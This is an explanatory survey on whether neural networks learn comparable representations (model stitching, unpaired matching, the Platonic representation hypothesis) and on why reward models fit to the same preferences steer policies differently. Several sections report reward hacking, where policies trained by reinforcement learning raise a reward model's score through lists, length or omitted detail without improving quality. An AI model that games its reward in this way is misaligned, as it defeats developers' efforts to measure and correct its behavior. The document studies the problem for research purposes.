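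Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch succeeded, especially in the later layers. Accuracy fell as they added noise to the random clusters, making them harder to separate. A successful stitch therefore shows that the sender separates the classes, but not which features it uses. Reasoning shortcuts are similar, in that different concepts can produce the same correct labels.

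*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) gives a theoretical result in the other direction. It shows that, under certain conditions, a high score on a measure of whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar limits how much accuracy a stitch between them can lose. Similar representations should therefore stitch well, although dissimilar ones may also do so.

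### Does comparing representations directly help?

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suspected the problem before Smith and colleagues' experiments. In *Model Stitching*, they stitched every pair of 16 small image classifiers and found that late layers of one fitted well into much earlier layers of another. They suggested that the stitch might produce unrealistic activations that still led to the right label, but their measurements were inconclusive.

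Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for this explanation. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, or to the same layer in another copy:

| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two copies | Transformer, two copies |
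|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitch | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

Task training often gave a layer a higher similarity score with some other layer than with itself, even though training started from the direct-matching solution. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, these detectors completely separated the task-trained stitch's output from the receiver's own activations. When direct matching gave a high similarity score, the directly matched stitch's output looked normal to the detectors.

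They conclude that when a task-trained stitch fails, the failure can still be evidence against similarity. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because a failure may mean only that training didn't find a good map.

Direct matching is better, but it also depends on the inputs used for fitting. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a sender network on CIFAR-10 images with an added colored pixel that revealed the class, then stitched it to a receiver network trained on ordinary images. In deep layers, every fitting method, including direct matching, indicated high similarity. The images used for fitting contained both the pixel and the ordinary image features, so a map from one network's clusters to the other's fitted well.

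Their alternative also tests which differences between inputs the sender ignores:

1. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents the image.
2. They run the receiver alone on this synthetic input and fit the stitch to reproduce its response.
3. They test the combined network on real images.

If both networks rely on similar features, the receiver should respond to the synthetic input much as it does to the original. But if the sender uses only the colored pixel, the rest of the synthetic input can be noise. A receiver that uses the animal to classify the image then produces an unrelated output, and the stitch learns the wrong outputs for real images. With this method, the similarity between the shortcut sender and the ordinary receiver fell to chance, while the similarity between two ordinary networks with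 different random seeds stayed above chance.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also measured behavior on inputs designed to separate two cues. They fitted stitches on images with pixel patterns that neither network had seen before, then reassigned the patterns to different classes. Agreement with the receiver fell under every ordinary method, which showed that the stitch itself had learned to use the patterns. With the new method, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero. Smith and colleagues measured accuracy only on held-out examples of the kind they had used for fitting, as did Balogh and Jelasity. The new method has been tested only on image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of true similarity to check it against.

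### Matching without known pairs

Direct matching requires both networks' representations of the same inputs, but sometimes we have two collections of representations and don't know which items correspond. We then have to match them using only the distances between items within each collection and how those items are distributed.

Suppose two networks each represent four kinds of answer at the corners of a square. The first coordinate is +1 for honest and −1 for dishonest, and the second is +1 for helpful and −1 for unhelpful. There are 4! = 24 ways to match the corners of one square to those of the other. Eight of them preserve every distance: four rotations (including leaving the square as it is) and four reflections.

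One reflection swaps honesty with helpfulness. It leaves "honest and helpful" and "dishonest and unhelpful" in place, and exchanges "honest and unhelpful" with "dishonest and helpful". If someone used this map to transfer an honesty probe from one network to the other, the probe would measure helpfulness instead.

Known pairs, or *anchors*, reduce the ambiguity only if they rule out some of the remaining maps. If we know where "honest and helpful" goes, only the correct map and the one that swaps honesty and helpfulness remain. Adding the adjacent corner, "honest but unhelpful", rules out the swap. The opposite corner, "dishonest and unhelpful", would not, because honesty and helpfulness have the same value there, so swapping them leaves that corner in place.

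The number of anchors needed also depends on the shape. If the corners formed a rectangle with unequal sides, only four maps would preserve every distance, and one anchor would be enough. An irregular four-sided shape would need no anchors.

*Gromov–Wasserstein* methods apply this idea to larger collections. In the simplest version, they look for the matching π that minimizes

Σᵢⱼ (D_A(i, j) − D_B(π(i), π(j)))²

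where D_A and D_B are the distances within each collection. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, show that rearranging the items by any symmetry of D_A leaves this sum unchanged. The data can therefore determine the matching only up to such symmetries. Adding points doesn't help if they preserve the pattern: a regular 5 × 5 grid has the same eight symmetries as the square.

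### How symmetric are real representations?

Xu and Kanan studied this with colors. If hue is an angle on a circle, nine evenly spaced hues have 18 symmetries. In simulations with this geometry, searching 64 times as much barely reduced the matching error. Human similarity judgments of nine such colors were less regular, and when the matching used these judgments, more searching raised the share of fully correct matchings from 62% to 100%.

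They then took 93 representations from 12 vision models, split the units of each into halves, and matched colors between the halves. Both halves came from the same network, so the correct matching was known. With the nine evenly spaced hues, 75% of the matchings failed catastrophically, meaning many colors ended up far from their correct positions. With nine colors chosen to avoid symmetry, only 2% did. None of the 93 representations was exactly symmetric, so near-symmetry was enough to cause failures.

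Real objects are less regular than evenly spaced colors. Xu and Kanan searched for large rearrangements of 200 everyday objects that would barely change the distances between them, which were based on human similarity judgments. The least disruptive rearrangement they found had a relative cost of 0.224, compared with exactly 0 for the regular designs. The search could have missed a less disruptive one, so this result doesn't prove safety. Nine randomly chosen colors had a similar cost, 0.175, and still led to catastrophic failures in 15% of cases.

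In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the correct map is unique if and only if the data have no exact symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the data, other than leaving it unchanged, that preserves both the distances and how common each kind of input is. Such symmetries are exceptional, because an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove all of them, while a sufficiently small change can't introduce one into data that have none.

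They tested their method on image models without any pairs. On handwritten digits, it found the correct counterpart among 10,000 held-out images about 96–99% of the time. Faces were harder because a mirrored face looks almost as typical as the original. The method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs, but in the other seven the map sent 87–99% of held-out faces to their mirror images. These maps fitted the distances and nearly fitted the distribution, so a measure of fit alone would hardly have distinguished them from the correct ones.

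Matching by distance also requires distances to be similar in the two networks, and often they aren't. For models of the same digits trained with different assumptions, ordinary distances between representations had a correlation of 0.71. Syrota and colleagues instead measured how much the decoded image changes between two points, which raised the correlation above 0.97. They also note that some common training methods spread representations evenly over a sphere. A perfectly even spread would be the worst case for unpaired matching, because every rotation of the sphere would preserve it.

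### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* holds that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Smith and colleagues argue that such a model can't explain their stitching results, since random noise has no model of reality. But they acknowledge that Huh and colleagues relied mainly on similarities in structure and used stitching only as supporting evidence, so the hypothesis could be true even if stitching is a poor test of it.

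*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two related views, such as two captions of one photograph, while a second condition stops it from giving every input the same vector. The theorem assumes that networks trained on different kinds of data learn from pairs that relate the same states of the world, and that the best solution is unique up to rotation. Under these assumptions, the networks learn the same representation up to a rotation or reflection.

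They also compared text models with DINOv2, an image model, by measuring how many of the ten nearest neighbors were the same for matching images and texts. Their text JEPA, with 109 million parameters, had an overlap of 18.4%, compared with 15.4% for a language model with 72 billion parameters. Random neighbors would overlap by about 1%. The overlap measures how well the representations match but doesn't identify any particular concept in them. In a test of behavior, they aligned the JEPA with an image model without using matched image-text pairs, then classified images into 100 categories. The correct category was among the top five for 64% of images, compared with 5% by chance.

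*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) argues that an objective of this kind can at best identify a shared subspace, not its axes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the distances between views unchanged, so the loss can't favor one set of axes over another. Two networks could therefore hold the same information on different axes, as in the two earlier descriptions of sentiment and formality.

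Balestriero and LeCun accept this and show that in k dimensions, k linearly independent pairs determine the rotation between two networks through the Procrustes formula. Li shows that with only r such pairs, the other k − r dimensions can still be rotated or reflected in any way. In the square, k = 2, so one pair leaves a reflection undetermined. A pair from the opposite corner adds nothing because its vector is −1 times the first. Even with enough pairs, we learn only how to translate between the networks. Someone still has to supply labels to find out which direction stands for honesty.

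Li's stronger objection applies when the two views in a pair always show the same state of the world and each view is enough to determine that state. Many unrelated functions of the state would then achieve a perfect loss. For example, with 60 possible states and eight dimensions, two perfectly trained networks could have uncorrelated outputs. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because its uniqueness assumption fails.

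This is consistent with the theorem, which is conditional and also allows pairs of different but related states. It is also consistent with the experiments, in which training on two captions of one image generally produced better alignment than training on parts of a single caption. The experiments support the claim that the choice of training pairs affects alignment, but they don't confirm the theorem. Li points out that they don't meet its assumptions, partly because a caption describes only some of what an image shows.

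### Do alignments carry concepts to new kinds of text?

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It proposes a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which one can learn to translate between text models' embeddings without any pairs of embeddings of the same text. Its method, vec2vec, trains translators on a million embeddings from each of two models, with different texts used for each model. Training rewards translations that resemble the target model's own embeddings, preserve the similarities between texts, and stay close to the original when translated back.

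On held-out text of the same kind, from Wikipedia and users' search queries, 82–100% of translated embeddings were closest to the correct embedding out of 8,192. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs for each pair of models because training was unstable. Accuracy was much lower, between 0% and 72%, when one model was CLIP, which also learned from images.

They then applied the same translators to new kinds of text. On 800 tweets, accuracy was at least 80% for 19 of the 20 translation directions. On medical records, it ranged from 1% to 100%, and was 21% or lower for half the directions. Only two directions reached 100%, both between the same pair of models, which were so similar that their embeddings matched without translation on the original kind of text.

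The researchers also tried to read concepts from the translated embeddings. For tweets, they checked whether the topic description closest to an embedding was correct. It was correct for 24–38% of translated embeddings, about as often as for the target models' own embeddings (24–34%). For medical records, they checked whether any of the ten closest disease descriptions was correct. At least one was correct for 9–90% of records with translated embeddings, compared with 76–100% with the target models' own embeddings.

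These failures hardly showed in the usual measure of fit, the average cosine similarity between translated and correct embeddings. For one pair of models, it was 0.83 on the original kind of text and 0.82 on medical records, while the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%.

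## Do reward models trained on the same preferences lead to the same behavior?

Reward models trained on the same preferences can lead to noticeably different behavior, even when they are equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Choosing the wrong reward model changes what the policy learns to do, whereas a wrong probe misleads an overseer about the network. Optimization amplifies these differences in behavior because it favors the outputs that each reward model overrates.

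### How developers fit and use a reward model

Preference data consist of prompts, each with an answer y⁺ that someone preferred and an answer y⁻ that they rejected. The formula σ(r₁ − r₂), which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer, is called the Bradley–Terry model. Training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31.

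The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-n* selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the developer instead adjusts the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

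π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and score 2 and 1. With λ = 1, the optimal policy favors the first by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. With λ = 0.1, it favors the first by e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

### Ambiguities that leave the best policy unchanged

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every answer's score for prompt x doesn't change the loss. It also doesn't change which of n answers scores highest. The optimal policy above stays the same too, because the constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor.

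The constant can change which answer a developer chooses when they combine several reward models. Suppose model 1 scores answers A and B as 1 and 0, and model 2 scores them as 0 and 3. If model 1's scores are all 10 points higher, the lower of the two scores is always model 2's, so a developer who uses the minimum will choose B. If model 2's scores are 10 points higher instead, the lower score is always model 1's, and the developer will choose A. A median across three or more models has the same problem. The mean doesn't, because the constants shift it equally for both answers.

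*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the constant by adding a small penalty, 0.01 · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², to the training loss. The penalty pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out more generally which ambiguities are harmless. They consider an agent that moves through a series of states and receives a reward R(s, a, s′) for going from state s to state s′ by action a. Each later reward counts for less, by a factor γ per step. One harmless change, called *potential shaping*, assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds

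γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each reward. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every path from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best path is still the best. If we think of writing an answer as a path that starts from the prompt, this shift is the constant C(x).

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight λ, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

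Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons can determine the reward function almost completely. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between all possible paths from the starting states, and people whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward functions that match these comparisons can differ only by a form of potential shaping and in the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach. Neither difference affects which policies are optimal.

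The mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how much more people value one outcome than another. If people never erred, three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 1.5 would produce the same comparisons as three worth 0, 1 and 10. But a gamble with an even chance of the best or worst outcome is worth 0.75 in the first case and 5 in the second. The middle outcome is worth 1 in both, so the gamble is the better choice only in the second case. If the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the best outcome over the middle one 62% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

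An ambiguity in the learned reward that is harmless in one environment can become harmful in another. Suppose researchers infer rewards from an expert's behavior, and one action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each state gives the same average as 11 for A and −9 for B, so the expert would behave identically under both. If the action leads to A 90% of the time in a new environment, its average reward is still 1 under the first set of rewards but 9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for this kind of data, the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old one's.

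Comparisons between paths rule out that particular freedom, but they provide no information about steps that were unreachable when people made the comparisons. Language models are much further from meeting the theorem's assumptions. Their preference data are finite and cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and during training, a policy can start to write answers unlike any that people compared.

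### Twenty-five reward models with one set of preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining.

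They then fine-tuned each version five times, again changing only the seed, to produce 25 reward models for each size and task. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The first two used human comparisons, and the third used labels for individual examples.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For helpfulness, they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for any task and model size.

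Two models that are both 71% accurate can disagree with each other much more often than two that are both 99% accurate. By the earlier limit of 2R + ε, two classifiers that are each wrong on 28.6% of comparisons can disagree on up to 57% of them. Better training can lower this limit only so far, because people often disagree about which answer is better. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) puts the usual agreement between human annotators at 60–75%.

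Eisenstein and colleagues then gave the reward models the same sets of summaries and checked how often two models chose the same one. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

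With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time at every model size, for both summaries and helpfulness. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, even though their fine-tuning seeds differed. So the random seed used in pretraining, before anyone collected preferences, affected which answers the reward model later selected.

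Several of the 64 summaries may be about equally good, so the models' scores are a better measure of their disagreement than their choices. A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model that chose it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under models with different seeds. The improvement over a random summary was therefore about 89% as large under models with the same seed and 76% as large under models with different seeds, so the models had learned a good deal in common.

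### Why optimization finds the disagreements

A reward model may score an answer highly because the answer is good or because the model overrates it, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for both. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The better-scoring of two answers then scores 0.80 on average, with 0.40 from quality and 0.40 from error. The best of 16 scores 2.50 on average, with 1.25 from each. A second reward model with independent errors would give these chosen answers average scores of only 0.40 and 1.25, so the gap between the two models' scores grows with the number of answers compared.

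The Reddit summaries followed this pattern closely. About 76% of the improvement also appeared when reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the summaries, for the best of 2, 16 and 64 alike. The absolute gap grew from 0.15 for the best of 2 to 0.53 for the best of 64. Best-of-n selection only chooses among answers the starting policy already writes, so the growing gap in this range seems to come from stronger selection rather than more unusual answers.

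Reinforcement learning can amplify a disagreement much more. If one reward model favors answer A over answer B by 0.5 more than another does, then by the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of A against B are e^(0.5/λ) times as high under the first model. This factor is 2.7 for λ = 0.5 and 148 for λ = 0.1.

Reinforcement learning can also produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at regular intervals during training and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less correlated as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was small, and were less correlated between models with different pretraining seeds. Like D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet, the 25 reward models agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones, but here the training process generates the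 unfamiliar inputs.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several (an *ensemble*) and combine their scores. The table shows four ways to combine the scores of five reward models for three hypothetical answers. Answer A is good, answer B is poor but overrated by one model, and answer C is poor but overrated by all five.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
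|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| B | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.94 | 1.9 |

The mean still selects B over A because of a single extreme score, while the other three methods select A. All four methods select C when it is available, because the reward models do not disagree about it.

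Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five that had different pretraining seeds and ensembles of five that had different fine-tuning seeds. They judged the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. The table gives results for Reddit summaries, averaging each ensemble's scores. The first column shows the share of posts for which the judge scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy. The other columns show the judge's average scores after reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01).

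| Reward | Best of 64, 3B models | Reinforcement learning, 3B | Reinforcement learning, 770M | Reinforcement learning, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.73 | 1.43 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 2.36 | 1.56 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 2.37 | 2.04 | −0.82 |

Both kinds of ensemble beat single models. In reinforcement learning, varying the pretraining seed instead of the fine-tuning seed raised the judge's score by about 0.5 for the two smaller model sizes, but made almost no difference for the largest. With the smallest models, even the better ensemble didn't prevent *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward model's score without improving in quality. Reducing the penalty from λ = 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.37 to −0.82 with the ensemble of five pretraining seeds, and from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model.

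The more cautious ways of combining scores made less difference than the example might suggest. When reward models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 64 responses, the mean score gave a win rate of 90.0% and the minimum gave 88.3%. The cautious methods did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models on Reddit summaries.

The judge had been trained on the same preferences as the models it was judging, so it could make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used a second judge, PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. A judge trained on the same preferences can therefore make a policy look better than it is.

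### Mistakes that every member shares

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the reward models make, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several of these by inspecting the trained policies:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the conversational answers in the preference data contained a list, among both preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble.
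- **Length and copying.** Preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more from the post. Training with the ensemble doubled both the length and the longest copied passage.
- **Missing detail.** Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. A summary that states less has less to get wrong.

The reward models partly diverged in the list result, since two of the five didn't push the policy as far in this direction, but the ensemble followed the majority. In the news task, every reward model rewarded short summaries, and ensembles improved little on single models, whichever seeds differed between their members.

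Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. There, the models can all extend the same slight trend, such as a preference for longer summaries, well past the point where people would agree with it. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that its models are right.

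Disagreement is more informative than agreement, and could help developers decide which answers people should compare next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot of a related idea, training on the prompts where automated judges disagreed most. The pilot found no reliable improvement over training on random prompts, but it used only three seeds.

### Why another study was more optimistic

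Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate this problem. They trained five reward models from the same pretrained network, varying only the fine-tuning seed. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than human preferences, to label the comparisons and evaluate the results. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

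They compared taking the mean of the reward models' scores with two cautious methods, taking the minimum and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. For best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell with the mean, but not with either cautious method.

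Reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the gold score from falling, and this noticeably reduced the final score.

The studies' results may differ because they count different things as mistakes. When a gold model supplies the labels, anything it scores highly is counted as correct. If it overrates long answers, reward models that learn to do the same are also counted as correct, so the experiment can't reveal the shared bias. Reversed labels are also random, so they don't teach every member the same preference, whereas a slight human tendency to favor longer summaries might. Coste and colleagues' results are good evidence that ensembles can correct mistakes that vary between members. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and examined the outputs, so their results give a better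 idea of which mistakes remain after ensembling.

### Ten scores from one network

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) tested whether reward models can disagree even when they share the same representation. They describe their ten reward models as independently trained, but all ten share one network. They partly trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and continued training the output layers. Each output layer was a linear function of the same 2,048 activations, so this is close to fitting ten probes on one fixed representation.

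The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from about 3 to 14. To rule out constant offsets, Banerjee and colleagues also examined the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which varied substantially too.

That doesn't establish that the models would choose different answers. If one model prefers an answer by 2 points and another prefers it by 6, they still choose the same answer. Some of the variation may also be left over from the random starting weights. The output layers were trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the optimizer, AdamW, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. Each weight therefore probably changed by no more than about 0.02 in total, which is similar to the size of typical starting weights in a layer this wide.

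Banerjee and colleagues also tried a KL penalty that grows with the variance of the scores, so that the policy moves less where the reward models disagree. They fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 eighty times with this penalty and eighty times with an ordinary one. A larger reward model scored the final policy below the starting one in 5% of runs with the new penalty and 29% of runs with the ordinary one. Average quality was about the same with both penalties.

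These results are encouraging, but the new penalty was probably stronger overall than the ordinary one. The ordinary penalty had a weight of 1, while the new one used the variance as its weight, and the median variance in the tests was above 3. The extra strength could make the results more consistent even if the variance carried no useful information. A fairer test would compare the new penalty with an ordinary one of the same average strength.

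### Values inherited from pretraining

When several reward models fit the preference data equally well, the network's pretrained representations influence which one training finds. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this by changing only the pretraining seed. Developers usually choose between base models from different companies, which differ in more than the seed.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading public reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about *agency*, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about *communion*, such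 as "love" and "friends". One pair of models came from the same developer and was trained on the same preferences, yet the Llama-based model's top answer was a variant of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's was a variant of "Love".

The public reward models could differ for other reasons, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data helped, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap. But the same amount of data didn't close the gap between either of these models and one trained from a third base model, Qwen. Two public reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

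The difference was already present in the base models. The formula for the optimal policy can be reversed to find the reward that would turn one model into another:

r(x, y) = λ · log(π₂(y | x)/π₁(y | x)) + C(x)

Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion parameters) into a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion) for all 21 pairings, giving less weight to words that neither model was likely to use. In every pairing, this reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. Using larger models may therefore not remove the influence of pretraining on values. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that the effect of the pretraining seed persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

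These experiments measured scores for single words, not the behavior of policies trained with the reward models. The two base models also differ in size, design and training data, so we can't tell which of these causes the gap. Still, the differences lie in a consistent direction, so a developer who averages five Llama-based reward models will keep whatever preference they all inherited from Llama.

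### Equal accuracy, unequal training

Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies. Suppose a policy can give answers A, B or C, but almost never gives C. One reward model scores the three answers as 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them as 0, 0.01 and 1. If C is best and A is worst, both models rank the answers correctly, and best-of-n selection picks the same answer with either. But in reinforcement learning, the second model gives the policy almost no training signal to favor B over A.

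Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the answers that the policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that raising a policy's expected reward by a fixed amount takes a minimum training time, which depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The paper also proves, for a simplified type of policy, that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train the policy quickly and others arbitrarily slowly.

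To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate it, varying how many of the training comparisons came from the policy's own answers. Three of the five were nearly tied on ordinary comparisons between answers written by other models:

| Comparisons from the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
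|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |

The model with the highest accuracy on ordinary comparisons had the lowest accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This shows that an ordinary accuracy test can miss differences that matter for training. However, the three models learned from different comparisons, so this isn't a case of identical data leading to different results.

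They also altered the true reward so that it kept every ranking but had a variance of only 0.11. The policy improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with some less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imitations worked better than the unaltered true reward. With longer training, the gains from an imitation leveled off sooner and could reverse as the policy learned to exploit the imitation's errors. Accuracy therefore still matters, especially in longer training.

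The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, and different policies improved most with different reward models. Developers therefore can't determine how a reward model will affect behavior by testing it alone.

### Differences that come from the training run

Policies trained with different reward models may also differ for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as the random seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each. On one behavioral measure, the policies scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the first objective and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the second. Scores varied more between runs than between objectives, so a comparison of one run from each could have shown either objective scoring higher.

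Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to this because the policy generates its own training examples. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that different seeds lead a model to write different answers, and so receive different rewards, even with the same training data.

We can attribute a difference between two policies to their reward models only if it is larger than the differences between policies trained with the same reward model in separate runs. This variation between runs can be small. Coste and colleagues saw so little of it that they used a single reinforcement learning seed for many of their comparisons.

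## Can more data or well-chosen questions decide between mappings?

More data can decide between mappings if it includes inputs on which they disagree and someone can tell which mapping is right. A few such inputs can be more useful than thousands of ordinary examples. But they are often the hardest inputs to label, and a wrong label can lead a developer to choose the wrong mapping.

### Narrowing down 27 candidates

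In the driving example, 27 remappings give the right label under the ordinary rule, so more "stop" and "go" labels can't eliminate any of them. One alternative is *multi-task training*, in which the same concept extractor has to produce correct labels under several rules, such as the ordinary and emergency rules. Another is *concept supervision*, in which people directly label the concepts in some scenes.

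Marconato and colleagues worked out in 2023 how each method restricts the remappings. Under their conditions, each scene in the driving example has the following number of possible readings. Multiplying the numbers in a column gives the number of candidates.

| On the road | Ordinary rule only | Ordinary and emergency rules | Ordinary rule, plus concept labels for "red light only" and "pedestrian only" |
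|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Candidates** | **27** | **4** | **3** |

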